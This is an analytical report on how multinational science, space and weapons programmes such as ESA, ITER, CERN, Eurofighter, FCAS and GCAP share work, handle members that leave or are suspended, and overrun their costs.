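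The European Space Policy Institute objected in its *Directors Perspective* (2024) that Draghi wanted to end the system through which governments fund more than half of Europe's space industry but had no plan to replace the money. ESA helped to found the institute, but the objection is good, because an agency with half the budget would probably build fewer rockets even if it were more efficient.

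ESA chose to keep the rule and loosen it. A team of officials and industry representatives reported to the Council in December 2024 and recommended simpler procedures, fewer categories for calculating the return, and broader programmes within which money could move more easily. Members were due to vote on a revised policy at the ministerial meeting in November 2025. The main reform was evidently unfinished two weeks after that meeting, when Aschbacher (2025), ESA's Director General, wrote in *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting* that the agency "will" update its geo-return and procurement rules.

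ESA proposed a bigger change for the European Launcher Challenge, a competition for new rocket companies. Its "fair contribution" approach reverses the usual order: firms compete first and choose their own suppliers, and governments then adjust their payments to match where the work went. In the radar example, A's firm would win at €50 million with its usual suppliers, and A would pay for the work done there. C would receive no work and pay nothing.

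This avoids the extra €4 million, but it requires A's government to have the money ready before it knows whether its firm will win. It also does nothing to build an industry in C.

The launcher competition attracted more than €900 million in pledges, twice what ESA had asked for, according to Avaz's *Evropa ulaže rekordne sume u svemirski program*, a Bosnian report based on Deutsche Welle. ESA announced the first awards in August 2026 (*First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge*).

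| Company | Contract | Main funder | Other funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isar Aerospace (Germany) | €197.8 million | Germany | Austria, Norway |
| Rocket Factory Augsburg (Germany) | €186.9 million | Germany | United Kingdom |
| PLD Space (Spain) | €158.9 million | Spain | Germany |

ESA was still completing the award to a fourth company, MaiaSpace. None of the three winners had reached orbit, and each must do so before 2028.

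Every company gets most of its money from its own government. This is an improvement on Ariane 6, because nobody has to divide the work on each rocket among 13 countries. But it is not quite a European competition for the best rocket, since a good company with a poor or uninterested government would have struggled to get the same support.

Ministers will meet again in Rome on 15 December 2026, mainly to discuss exploration. They will leave the larger funding decisions until 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *ESA outlines 'realistic' space ambitions ahead of key funding and policy decisions* (2026).

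## Sharing work in weapons programmes: Eurofighter, A400M, F-35 and their successors

Governments that develop a weapon together usually want work for their own firms in return for their money, as ESA's members do. ESA calculates a return coefficient from contracts it has already signed. Weapons programmes more often fix a work share, the part of development or production reserved for one country's industry, before the design is finished. The Eurofighter, A400M and F-35 programmes share work in different ways.

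| | Eurofighter | A400M | F-35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Four governments, by consensus | Seven governments, through a joint agency | United States |
| How firms get work | In proportion to their country's orders | Through Airbus, roughly in line with orders | By bidding, without a guaranteed share |
| Who bears development overruns | The four governments | Airbus, until the governments eased the contract | Mostly the United States |

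### Eurofighter: work in proportion to orders

Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom share Eurofighter's costs and work in proportion to the number of aircraft each plans to buy. This rewards a government for announcing a large order while the partners are dividing the work, then cutting the order later.

The four governments agreed to produce 620 aircraft, of which Britain was to buy 232, or 37.4%. If Britain alone had then cut its order to 160 but kept 37.4% of the work, its factories would have done the work for 205 aircraft, 45 more than it was buying, and the other three governments would have paid for the extra work.

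The partners limited this problem by renegotiating. According to the National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a report by Britain's public spending auditor, all four governments reduced their planned orders. Britain made the smallest proportional cut, so its work share rose from 33% in development to 37.4% in production. On Tornado, an earlier joint aircraft, Britain's share rose from 42.5% to 47.7% when Germany cut 98 aircraft. The partners seem to have adjusted the Eurofighter shares only for production, which would have let governments with shrinking orders keep their share of the development work for years, though they presumably kept paying for it too.

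Renegotiation can take years. In 1993 Germany cut its order for a joint artillery-locating radar from 28 to 5, which raised the unit cost by 25%. The partners needed 42 months to negotiate savings with the contractor and get national approvals.

Splitting the work also loses some of the savings from a larger order. Each Eurofighter country, for example, has its own final assembly line. The auditors' consultants estimated that unit production costs fall by up to 10% each time output doubles, and that joint programmes achieve about half of that saving. On those figures, going from 232 aircraft to 620 would make each aircraft up to 14% cheaper in a national programme, but only about 7% cheaper in a joint one. In one exception, the United States and a group of four European countries set up parallel production lines for the same rocket system, and their unit costs were initially comparable.

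### What Britain paid for Eurofighter

Britain's costs come from the National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), which uses the aircraft's British name.

| | Approved | Forecast in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Development | £3.2 billion | £6.7 billion |
| Production | £13.5 billion | £13.5 billion |
| Aircraft | 232 | 160 |
| Cost per aircraft | £72 million | £126 million |

Britain's total Eurofighter cost rose by 20%, while the cost per aircraft rose by 75%. Production stayed within its approved budget only because Britain bought 72 fewer aircraft. A ministry that reports only whether it kept to its budget can therefore hide a very large overrun. Some of the increase came from plans to make the later aircraft more capable than Britain first intended.

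The auditors attributed £2.2 billion of the £3.5 billion increase to inefficient joint management, obligations to partners and difficult technology, but could not separate these causes. Another £1 billion was mostly the cost of capital during the delays. Their consultants found that each aircraft cost about as much to produce as comparable aircraft, so the original production estimate was too low.

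Britain received its first Eurofighter in June 2003 instead of December 1998, a delay of 54 months. The auditors attributed 22 months of the delay to the joint arrangements and 32 to technology, which rigid work shares made harder to manage. In 1995, according to The Independent, the auditors had linked work-sharing to a three-year delay and a development overrun of £662 million, or 23%.

The need for consensus continued to cause delays after delivery. In 2008–09 the Royal Air Force flew its Typhoons for 10,000 hours, while each of the other three air forces flew fewer than 4,000. Britain also wanted the aircraft to be able to attack ground targets sooner than its partners did, so they had less reason to hurry. The rules suggested 40 working days for a decision. A British-only ground attack upgrade took four years from the first request to industry, while the first stage of a four-nation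 upgrade was expected to take seven. Consensus does not explain the whole difference, because the four-nation upgrade was bigger.

### A400M: a fixed price for an unknown aircraft

In 2003 seven governments ordered 180 A400M transport aircraft from Airbus at a fixed price of about €20 billion, which had to cover development as well as production. OCCAR, a joint procurement agency, managed the contract. Its founders had wanted to balance each country's share of the work across many programmes instead of within each one.

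The choice of engine was less sensible. Airbus had leaned towards a Canadian-made engine, but European governments pressed for a European one, and Airbus chose a new turboprop from a consortium of four European companies. Problems with the engine's control software helped delay the first flight until December 2009.

By early 2010 Airbus was threatening to abandon the A400M. In March the governments agreed to pay €2 billion more and to provide another €1.5 billion in return for a share of future export revenue. They also cut the order to 170 aircraft. France received the first one in August 2013, about four years late. Excluding inflation and the €1.5 billion, the governments' price per aircraft rose by about 16%, from €111 million to €129 million. This greatly understates the overrun, because Airbus itself lost billions of euros.

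The fixed price protected taxpayers from much of the overrun. But seven air forces were waiting for the aircraft and only one company was building it, so the threat to hold Airbus to the contract was not very credible. A fixed price works better for an aircraft that has already flown and uses an engine the manufacturer chose.

### F-35: one leader and its own overruns

Britain paid about 10% of the cost of the F-35's early demonstration phase, a share the National Audit Office thought would give it only limited influence. Partner firms compete for subcontracts with no guaranteed share of the work, so the partners do not have to divide the work again when one country cuts its order.

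The F-35 relied less on consensus and work shares than Eurofighter but has not done much better on cost, which suggests that these were not the main causes of overruns. In 2001 the Pentagon expected to pay $233 billion for 2,866 aircraft, and by 2012 it expected to pay about $396 billion for 2,457. The average cost per aircraft doubled from $81 million to $161 million, partly because of inflation over a longer production run.

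The F-35 programme's estimated cost is still rising. It grew from $485 billion to $536 billion in about three years, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Projects 10% Rise in F-35 Program Cost*, and now covers purchases through 2049. Block 4, a major upgrade, will cost over $6 billion more than first estimated and finish at least five years late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Contractors delivered aircraft an average of 238 days late in 2024, and the Pentagon kept paying them incentive fees even as deliveries got slower.

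American F-35s are also unable to fly their missions much of the time. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that from fiscal year 2021 to 2025, the share of time an aircraft could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of time it could perform all of them fell from 38% to 25%. Spare parts are scarce, and the programme office wants $13.7 billion more than it had planned through 2031 to fix these problems. GAO also found that some earlier incentive fees had rewarded readiness below what the armed services required.

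The F-35's main advantage is production volume. Manufacturers had built more than 1,345 by August 2026, while Eurofighter's four partners and first two export customers had ordered 559 by 2011. A single leader can also settle design disputes quickly, as NASA can on the space station, but it can underestimate costs or write bad contracts as easily as a committee can.

### The square-root rule

As a rule of thumb, defence planners estimate the cost of joint development by multiplying the cost of national development by the square root of the number of partners. The table applies this rule to an aircraft that one country could develop for €10 billion, with partners paying equal shares.

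| Partners | Total cost | Cost to each member | Saving for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 billion | €10 billion | – |
| 2 | €14.1 billion | €7.1 billion | 29% |
| 4 | €20 billion | €5 billion | 50% |

Whether joint development saves money depends on what the countries would otherwise do. If four countries would each have developed their own aircraft, at a total cost of €40 billion, they save €20 billion by working together. But if three of them would have been content to buy the fourth's aircraft, joint development wastes €10 billion.

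The best available test is in the 2001 audit, which found five programmes for which British officials had estimated the cost of both a joint and a national version.

| Programme | Partners | Rule's prediction, as share of national cost | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141% | 141% |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 141% | 143% |
| Tornado | 3 | 173% | 161% |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 173% | 179% |
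| Eurofighter | 4 | 200% | 196% |

The figures fit the square-root rule remarkably well, perhaps suspiciously so. They are estimates from when governments approved the programmes, and nobody built the national versions. If the officials had the rule in mind when they made their estimates, the table is not evidence that the rule holds.

Even if the estimates are independent, they do not single out the square-root rule. A rule that adds a third of the national cost for each extra partner also comes within about 12 percentage points of every estimate. For seven partners, the square-root rule predicts 265% of the national cost and the alternative predicts 300%, but five programmes with two to four partners are not enough to establish which is right. The square-root rule also ignores how the partners organise themselves, so it treats a programme with one strong leader the same as one with four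 assembly lines.

Britain's experience with Eurofighter shows how an overrun can wipe out the saving from sharing development. Britain had a 33% share of a programme expected to cost 1.96 times as much as a national one, so it expected to pay about 65% of the national cost. Its approved share of £3.2 billion implies a national estimate of roughly £5 billion. Britain ended up paying £6.7 billion, so joining saved money on development only if a purely British fighter would have overrun by more than about a third. Given the F-35's record, it very likely would have, but the saving was probably much smaller than ministers had expected.

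### Are joint programmes slower?

The 2001 audit surveyed 36 joint programmes in which Britain was buying equipment. They were an average of 28 months late, and managers blamed 11 of those months, or 39%, on working with other countries. The largest cause in the survey was weak industrial organisation, followed by waiting for partner governments to approve the next phase. Ten years later, auditors attributed 22 of Typhoon's 54 months of delay, or 41%, to working with other countries.

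On these figures, joint programmes would still have been well over a year late on average without the delays attributed to partners. Collaboration could have caused less delay than this, because managers have an incentive to blame foreigners. It could also have caused more, since the original schedules already included some time lost to partners. On Eurofighter, for example, the partners took a year to agree on the aircraft's performance and another three to decide which parts needed new designs.

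Officials had expected from the start that joint development would cost 41% to 96% more than national development, so most of the extra cost of collaboration was already in the budget and did not count as an overrun. Managers attributed only £145 million of a £1.3 billion net development overrun to collaboration (about 11%, although the audit gives it as 2%).

Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, tested whether more partners mean longer development times. They found no evidence of this in a small regression or in a comparison of Airbus with Boeing, which is a reason not to assume that every new member adds a fixed delay. But they had few programmes to compare and admitted problems with the data, so they could easily have missed an effect of a year or two. Joint programmes could also be slower than national ones even if the fourth partner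 adds no more delay than the second.

### FCAS: a leader on paper

France, Germany and Spain tried to develop a fighter under the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which also included drones and a "combat cloud" to connect them. In 2019 Dassault of France and Airbus agreed that Dassault would lead on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and the cloud. They expected a demonstrator to fly in 2026, but Germany and France dropped the joint fighter in June that year (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). A headline put the size of the programme at $115bn (Singsit, 2026, *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme*).

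Dassault and Airbus had never agreed on what the lead role meant. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* reports that Dassault wanted effective control over the fighter's development and that the two companies also fought over intellectual property. Airbus, which represented the industries of two of the three countries once Spain had joined, objected to a smaller role in decisions. A lead partner backed by one of three governments is in a much weaker position than NASA or the Pentagon, which pay most of the cost of the programmes they lead.

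The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could land on a carrier and carry nuclear weapons, and Germany needed neither capability. The 2001 audit describes two earlier programmes, for a frigate and an air-to-air missile, that collapsed over fundamental differences because the partners had not set aside time to agree on detailed requirements.

Boris Pistorius, Germany's defence minister, told French and German legislators in November 2026 that the companies were to blame, not the governments. He also said that the founders had paid too little attention to organisation and contracts. His second point is better, because the governments themselves set incompatible requirements and went ahead without a clear contract.

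Work on the combat cloud continues, but each side is now planning its own aircraft. Defence24's *France buries FCAS and moves alone on Rafale’s successor* reports that France wants to begin a demonstrator phase in 2027 and full development in 2029. It will define the aircraft first and may admit partners later. The French air force wants the aircraft to fly conventional missions from 2040. UA.News' *France to develop Rafale successor independently after FCAS closure* reports that Dassault's chief executive says development could cost less than €50 billion, though he has an interest in the project because his company would do much of the work. If his estimate is right, the square-root rule suggests that three equal partners would have paid up to €29 billion each, so France may be paying up to €21 billion extra for control.

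Airbus has formed a group called Team Gen 6 with other German companies. Germany plans to choose in the first quarter of 2027 between an Airbus-led fighter and other options, including the British-Italian-Japanese fighter.

### GCAP: one company and one agency

Britain, Italy and Japan merged their national fighter plans in late 2022 to create the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). They aim to have the aircraft in service in 2035, about five years before France's is due.

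GCAP gives one company, Edgewing, responsibility for the whole design. BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company each own a third of Edgewing, which will keep design authority throughout the aircraft's life, according to Airforce Technology's *Edgewing opens Turin hub for GCAP fighter programme*. The three countries buy through a single GCAP Agency, which shares a headquarters with Edgewing in Reading, England, so engineers have one customer to ask about the requirements.

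Edgewing's arrangement looks much better than that of FCAS, though a joint company can still be slow. According to the 2001 audit, a weak company that three countries had created for a naval missile system caused a 19-month delay. Edgewing will need enough authority to tell a shareholder that it is not the best supplier of a part. Equal ownership settles formal control of the company, but it may also lead each government to expect a third of the interesting work.

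Funding still depends on three separate budgets. According to Kington (2026), in *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow*, Britain came up with essential money on the day GCAP's cash was due to run out. The agency then signed a £4.6 billion development contract with Edgewing on 3 July 2026, following one for £686 million in April. The July contract lasts 18 months and does not cover production aircraft (Channel 24, *Британія, Італія та Японія виділили 4,6 мільярда фунтів на винищувач шостого покоління*). Britain plans to spend £8.6 billion on GCAP over four years, including its share of such contracts.

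Italy has budgeted €875 million for GCAP in 2026, more than three times the €275 million it had projected, according to UA.News' *Italy raises GCAP funding to €875 million in 2026* (2026). The increase could reflect higher costs or earlier spending. BAE Systems is assembling a British demonstrator, and its first flight, planned for late 2027, is the next visible test of the programme.

Canada joined as an observer in July 2026. On 8 October Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed bringing in Germany, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *GCAP : Londres propose à l’Allemagne de rejoindre le programme* (2026). Berlin agreed to study the idea but stressed that it had made no decision.

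Under the square-root rule, a fourth equal partner would raise the total development cost from 173% to 200% of the cost of a national programme, but would reduce each existing member's payment by about 13%. Germany's orders would also make each aircraft cheaper to produce. However, Pistorius has acknowledged that Germany's entry would need the consent of all three members and could require a long renegotiation of contracts that took years to agree. The members could keep control of the design by offering Germany a place as a customer with subcontracts, as the United States did with its F-35 partners. Germany may well refuse, because it has just left one programme over control.

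## Handling members that leave, are suspended or return

After France and Germany dropped their joint fighter, each could start planning its own aircraft. ITER's members cannot split up as easily, because each makes parts of a single machine.

A government can formally withdraw from a project, or it can remain a member and stop paying. The other members can suspend it, or let a fixed-term agreement with it expire. A government that has left can also rejoin. Treaties usually have rules for withdrawal but often have few for the other cases.

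### Three exit clauses

Article 26 of the ITER treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, allows every member except Euratom, the host, to withdraw. A member can give notice only after the treaty has been in force for ten years, so the earliest possible date was 24 October 2017. The withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year, and the member still owes its full share of the construction cost.

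The space station treaty is much more lenient. Any partner can leave on one year's notice, and the partners then try to agree on the terms of its withdrawal. The strictest exit rule applies to Canada, which built the station's robotic arm. Canada would have to hand over the hardware, drawings, software and spare parts that the United States needs to keep using the arm.

| | ITER | CERN | Space station |
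|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest exit | End of 2018, on notice given from October 2017; never for the host | At the end of a financial year, after written notice | One year after notice |
| What a leaver owes | Its whole construction share | Its dues until it leaves | Whatever the partners agree |
| Penalty for not paying | None in the treaty | Loss of its vote | Possible loss of rights to use the station |
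| Expulsion | No provision | Two-thirds majority, if a member fails to meet its obligations | No provision |

ITER's clause has a gap, because a member that withdraws while the reactor is operating must also pay its share of dismantling it, but one that withdraws earlier does not. Research operation is due to start in 2034, so a member that gave notice by the end of 2032 could leave before it begins. It would owe its construction share but nothing for running or dismantling the reactor. This is partly reasonable, since a reactor that has never run is not radioactive. Few governments will want to pay for a reactor and leave just before the experiments, but the saving might appeal to a finance ministry.

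### The United States leaves and returns

The United States could leave ITER in 1998 without breaking an agreement because the six-year design agreement expired that July. Congress did not want to pay for more work. Europe, Japan and Russia extended the work without the United States.

After the United States left, the remaining parties redesigned the ITER reactor to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power instead of 1,500, and reduced the radius of the plasma ring from 8.1 metres to 6.2. The American exit was one reason, but they also found the larger machine too expensive and had begun to consider cheaper versions while the United States was still a member. The redesign was probably fortunate, since even the smaller reactor has cost far more than they expected.

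When the United States returned to ITER in 2003, the members that stayed had already paid for the new design. It still received the same one-eleventh share as the other non-host members. The others had good reason to be generous, because they needed someone to share the construction cost, but these terms meant that leaving during the design phase had cost the United States very little. Founders could discourage such departures by charging a returning member its share of what the others spent while it was away.

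### Staying without paying

Senator Lamar Alexander, who chaired the subcommittee that funds the Department of Energy, wrote three annual spending bills from fiscal year 2015 onward that ordered the United States to withdraw from ITER. According to Physics Today, negotiations with the House restored the funding in each of the two years before July 2016, when the treaty did not yet allow the United States to leave.

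Leaving ITER would not have saved the United States much money. *DOE Recommends US Stay in ITER* (Ambrose, 2016) reports that withdrawal could have cost the country more than $2 billion, because it would still have owed its share of construction. The Department of Energy also warned that leaving without paying could make it harder for the United States to join other international projects.

Congress kept the United States in ITER but provided much less money than the country's contribution required. AIP's *National Academies Panel Warns Against US Withdrawal From ITER* (2018) reports that the United States paid no cash towards the French site in fiscal years 2016 and 2017, leaving $65 million unpaid. Its in-kind contribution for 2017 was also about $50 million short. For 2018, the administration requested $63 million, less than a quarter of the $275 million the Department of Energy had estimated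 it would need.

The American project office laid off 17 subcontractors and rearranged its work so that the late parts would not delay construction. ITER could not simply give those parts to another member, because qualifying a new manufacturer often takes years. ITER's spokesman said the five other members with the same share were paying what they owed.

ITER's exit clause therefore probably helped keep the United States in the project, but it did not make Congress pay on time. A member that paid late kept its seat, its veto and its claim to the results.

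Under CERN's treaty (FCDO, 1960), a member loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined, though two thirds of the members can make an exception. Under the same rule at ITER, the United States would still have had its vote at the end of 2017, because it had missed two years of cash payments, which is exactly the limit. It would have lost its vote only after missing a third.

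A limit of one year would be better for a project under construction. It should apply to late components as well as late cash, since most of ITER's contributions are in kind. If a member loses its vote, its legislature may be even less willing to pay, so the member should get its vote back as soon as it catches up.

### Spain, Austria and Britain

Spain joined CERN in 1961, left in 1969 to save money and returned in 1983. The other members lost its dues, but they did not have to redesign anything, because Spain had contributed cash rather than an essential part of an accelerator. By the time Spain returned, CERN had built a much larger accelerator and used it to discover the W and Z particles.

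Austria nearly left CERN in 2009. On 7 May its science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would withdraw. Membership cost about €20 million a year, which he said was about 70% of what his ministry could spend on international research bodies. Physicists protested, and on 18 May Chancellor Werner Faymann overruled him. Austria would have remained a member until the end of 2010 anyway, so the reversal caused little disruption. This is a good argument for a long notice period, which gives governments time to reconsider.

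Britain left ITER without using the exit clause. It had never been a member in its own right and took part through Euratom, which it left in 2020 along with the European Union. As the host party, Euratom cannot withdraw from ITER, but individual countries can leave Euratom. Britain stopped contributing to the European agency that supplies ITER's parts, so the remaining countries had to cover its share of the European contribution.

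British firms have not been able to bid for ITER contracts since 2020, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023). In September 2023 the government decided not to rejoin Euratom's research programme and promised up to £650 million for fusion at home until 2027. The government said British industry's long absence from ITER "cannot be reversed". The British head of the Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, said the decision might have been very different if firms could have kept bidding.

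Britain's status was unresolved for three years, and during that time most of the contracts its firms wanted went to others. This is a reason to settle a departing member's status quickly.

Britain could still seek a cooperation agreement with ITER, as Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan have. Britain would have no vote and would have to negotiate access to intellectual property project by project. All seven members, including Russia, would have to approve the agreement.

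### Four ways to treat Russia

After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, four European-based projects had to decide what to do about Russia.

| Project | Russia's position | What Russia supplied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Observer with a five-year agreement | Scientists and parts for upgrades | Agreement expired on 30 November 2024 |
| FAIR | Founding shareholder | Accelerator parts | Suspended in 2022 |
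| ESA's Mars mission | Partner in one mission | The rocket and most of the lander | ESA ended the partnership in 2022 |
| ITER | Full member with a veto | Superconductor, a magnet coil and heating equipment | Still a member in December 2026 |

CERN had the easiest legal position because it could let its agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. It suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 but left the agreements to run out. Such agreements normally last five years and renew for another five unless one side gives six months' notice (CERN, 2023). The agreement with Belarus was due to expire on 27 June 2024, so notice had to be given by late December 2023. The Council decided on 15 December not to renew it.

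According to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024), the break with Russia left CERN and its partners to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for operating the experiments and 50 million francs of promised parts. These sums are much smaller than the 850 million francs that CERN had to find in 2001. CERN also had more than two years to move tasks to other institutes. About 90 scientists found new employers in Europe or the United States and could stay.

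Other scientists had to go home. Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024) puts the number affected at about 500. Russia now has a programme to find jobs for those who return, according to РИА Новости's *В РАН рассказали о программе трудоустройства физиков, вернувшихся из ЦЕРН* (2026).

CERN still has an agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow that gets nearly 80% of its budget from Russia. In June 2024, 13 of CERN's 23 members voted to end this agreement, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), which cites the Russian outlet T-invariant. Ending it required a two-thirds majority, or 16 votes.

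The agreement survived because it renewed by default and the Council needed a two-thirds vote to end it. If keeping it had required two thirds, at most ten members would have been in favour and it would have lapsed. Founders should choose the default before a crisis. Automatic renewal suits a supplier of essential parts, but a partner that nobody depends on can reasonably be asked to win a new vote every five years.

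FAIR had more to lose because Russia was its largest foreign shareholder and had promised about €178 million in 2005 prices, much of it as accelerator parts. The partners could still suspend Russia because Germany was willing to keep paying for the project. It is unclear how much of the €518.2 million that Germany and Hesse later offered went to replacing Russian parts. Suspending a shareholder does not cancel its shares, so FAIR may have to settle Russia's status later.

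ESA's Mars rover was almost ready when ESA stopped working with Russia in March 2022. A Russian rocket was due to launch it that September, and it would have landed on a largely Russian platform. ESA now plans to launch it in 2028, and in 2024 it signed a €522 million contract for the work, including a European lander. ESA was able to leave because it owned the rover and the partnership covered only one mission, but leaving delayed the planned launch by six years. ESA also now depends on NASA instead of Russia for some of the missing equipment.

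### Why Russia is still in ITER

In March 2022 a European Commission official, Jan Panek, told the European Parliament that the ITER treaty has no provision for excluding a member. Science|Business reports that he thought some form of sanction was possible, but that the seven members would find it hard to agree on one. Two of them, China and India, had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

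General treaty law lets the other parties act together against a state that seriously breaches a treaty, so Russia would have been easier to remove from ITER if it had stopped delivering. But the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, says in Antena 3's *UE spune că e imposibil să excludă Rusia din proiectul ITER* that Russia has met its obligations to the project.

The lack of an expulsion clause in the ITER agreement probably mattered less than European officials suggest. If expulsion had required the agreement of all six other members, removing Russia would have needed China's and India's votes. A simple-majority clause might have worked in 2022, but China, India and Russia probably would not have signed a treaty containing one in 2006.

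Russia's parts were also hard to replace. In 2022 it was a major supplier of superconductor for the magnets and was due to provide eight gyrotrons, a third of the planned number, to heat the plasma with microwaves. It has since delivered its large magnet coil, so the other members depend on it less. Jørgensen said operating the reactor would not depend on Russian intellectual property. Another test stand and four sets of gyrotron equipment are due in the coming months, according to Юрьева in *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%*.

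Relations between ITER and Russia have become closer in 2026. ITER signed a cooperation agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute in June, and Russia's science minister visited the site in July (Euronews, *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026), reprinted by the Armenian site mitk.am). In November the head of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, said that leaving had never been discussed (ВЗГЛЯД, *Глава Росатома Лихачев назвал Россию одним из лидеров мировой термоядерной гонки* (2026)). Russia's draft budget for 2027 to 2029 includes about 30.8 billion roubles for ITER (Soha, *Đầu tư 30,8 tỷ rúp, Nga mang chuỗi công nghệ*, a Vietnamese report based on the Russian news agency TASS).

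On 2 December Mikhail Kovalchuk, head of the Kurchatov Institute, said that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management. This is his own account, reported by the Russian state outlet ПРАЙМ in *Россия займет ряд мест в управленческой структуре международного реактора ИТЭР* (2026).

Ukrainian energy analyst Olena Lapenko argues that the real obstacle to limiting Russia's role is a lack of political will, and cites CERN as the counterexample (Европейская правда's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026)). The comparison is a weak argument for expulsion because Russia was never a member of CERN, which only had to let an agreement expire. The English version, European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026), concedes that the two organisations are not legally equivalent.

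Her argument about lesser measures is stronger. The treaty does not oblige ITER to sign new agreements with Russian institutes. Under the draft voting rules, Euratom and one ally could also block a Russian candidate for a senior post, although posts are supposed to reflect contributions. If several Russians do join the senior management, it will be because European governments preferred to avoid a dispute over their appointment.

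When the treaty expires in 2042, the other members could refuse to extend it, much as CERN did with its agreement, and sign a new one without Russia. But the Council has to decide on an extension by October 2036, two years after research operation is due to start, and any attempt to drop Russia would put the main experiments at risk. China and India would also have to agree to exclude Russia.

### What the exit clauses achieved, and what to hold in reserve

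The construction debt that a departing member would owe is the part of ITER's exit clause most likely to have deterred a member from leaving, since the US Department of Energy used it as an argument for staying. The clause also barred members from giving notice for ten years, which ruled out any formal exit before the end of 2018. Neither provision prevented the United States from paying its contributions late.

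Strict exit clauses may not be necessary for a successful project. CERN's members can leave fairly easily, yet only Yugoslavia and Spain have done so, and Spain came back. Space station partners can leave with one year's notice, but none has, although Russia has threatened to. Members mostly stay because they need the others or want the results. A debt clause is most useful early on, when there are no results and a departure would leave the others with a half-built machine.

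Founders should also prepare for a member that stays but stops contributing. The simplest protection is a cash reserve. For ITER, a reserve covering two years of a non-host member's cash dues would equal only about 18% of one year's cash budget, and it would have covered the $65 million the United States failed to pay. The Director-General should be able to use the reserve without a unanimous vote, because otherwise the member in arrears could block its use.

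Replacing a missing component quickly takes more than money. For each part that only one member makes, the central organisation should hold the drawings, the test records and a licence to have the part made elsewhere if that member stops work. Canada's obligation on the space station is a good model for this. The organisation should also qualify a second manufacturer or order spares early for the few parts that could stop the whole project and would take years to replace. Doing so for other parts isn't justified, because the spending will look wasteful if nobody leaves.

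## Judging whether many members cause the overruns

Megaprojects with a single owner usually overrun, so overruns on multinational ones are not enough to show that the number of governments involved is to blame.

In the table, the cost ratio is the final or latest cost divided by an earlier estimate.

| Project | Members | Proposal to agreement | Agreement to operation | Cost ratio | Delay | Control | Main contribution |
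|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | 7 | 21 years | 28 years (planned) | About 2 | 18 years | Unanimity on money | Components |
| Space station | 5 | 14 years | 13 years | 1.7 | 17 years | Lead partner | Hardware and services |
| LHC | About 20 | – | About 14 years | 1.2–1.3 | 3 years | Majority votes | Cash |
| ESS | 11 | – | 11 years (planned) | 1.3, for a smaller facility | 7–8 years | Weighted votes | Cash, with 38% in kind |
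| FAIR | 10 | – | Not finished | Unknown | At least 7 years | Company led by Germany | Cash, mostly German |
| Eurofighter | 4 | – | About 15 years | 1.75 per aircraft | 4.5 years | Consensus | Cash, with fixed work shares |
| A400M | 7 | – | 10 years | 1.2 per aircraft | About 4 years | Joint agency | Cash, at a fixed price |
| F-35 | 8 | – | – | 2.0 per aircraft | – | Lead nation | Cash, mostly American |

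ITER and the space station each began with a public announcement. The other projects grew out of older plans, so any starting date for them would be arbitrary. The F-35 has no single date of entry into service, because American forces received aircraft for years before any squadron was ready to fight.

The cost ratios are only roughly comparable. The ITER ratio comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026), which adds two increases of $5.2 billion to an initial $10 billion. The space station's ratio starts in 1993 and leaves out shuttle flights. The Eurofighter ratio covers only Britain, the F-35's includes inflation, and the A400M's excludes the billions that Airbus lost.

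Other studies of overruns have similar problems. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) warns about the choice of starting estimate, and *Appendix A How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* warns about designs that change after the first estimate.

Even so, the number of members clearly predicts little by itself. The LHC had the most members in the table and the shortest delay.

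### Projects with one owner

The largest collection of evidence on overruns comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish megaproject researcher. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the costs of 11,011 projects in 126 countries by dividing the actual cost by the estimate at the final investment decision, after removing inflation. The last column of the table comes from *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024), which uses a 2023 edition of the Oxford database.

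| Type of project | Number | Mean cost ratio | More than 50% over budget | On or under budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% | 61% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% | 42% |
| Defence | 115 | 1.52 | 20% | 49% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 1.60 | 42% | 9% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% | 59% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% | 3% |

The researchers sort projects by type rather than by how many governments own them, but most roads, mines and IT systems have one owner. They think their averages may be too favourable, because organisations that keep good records and share them are probably better managed than most.

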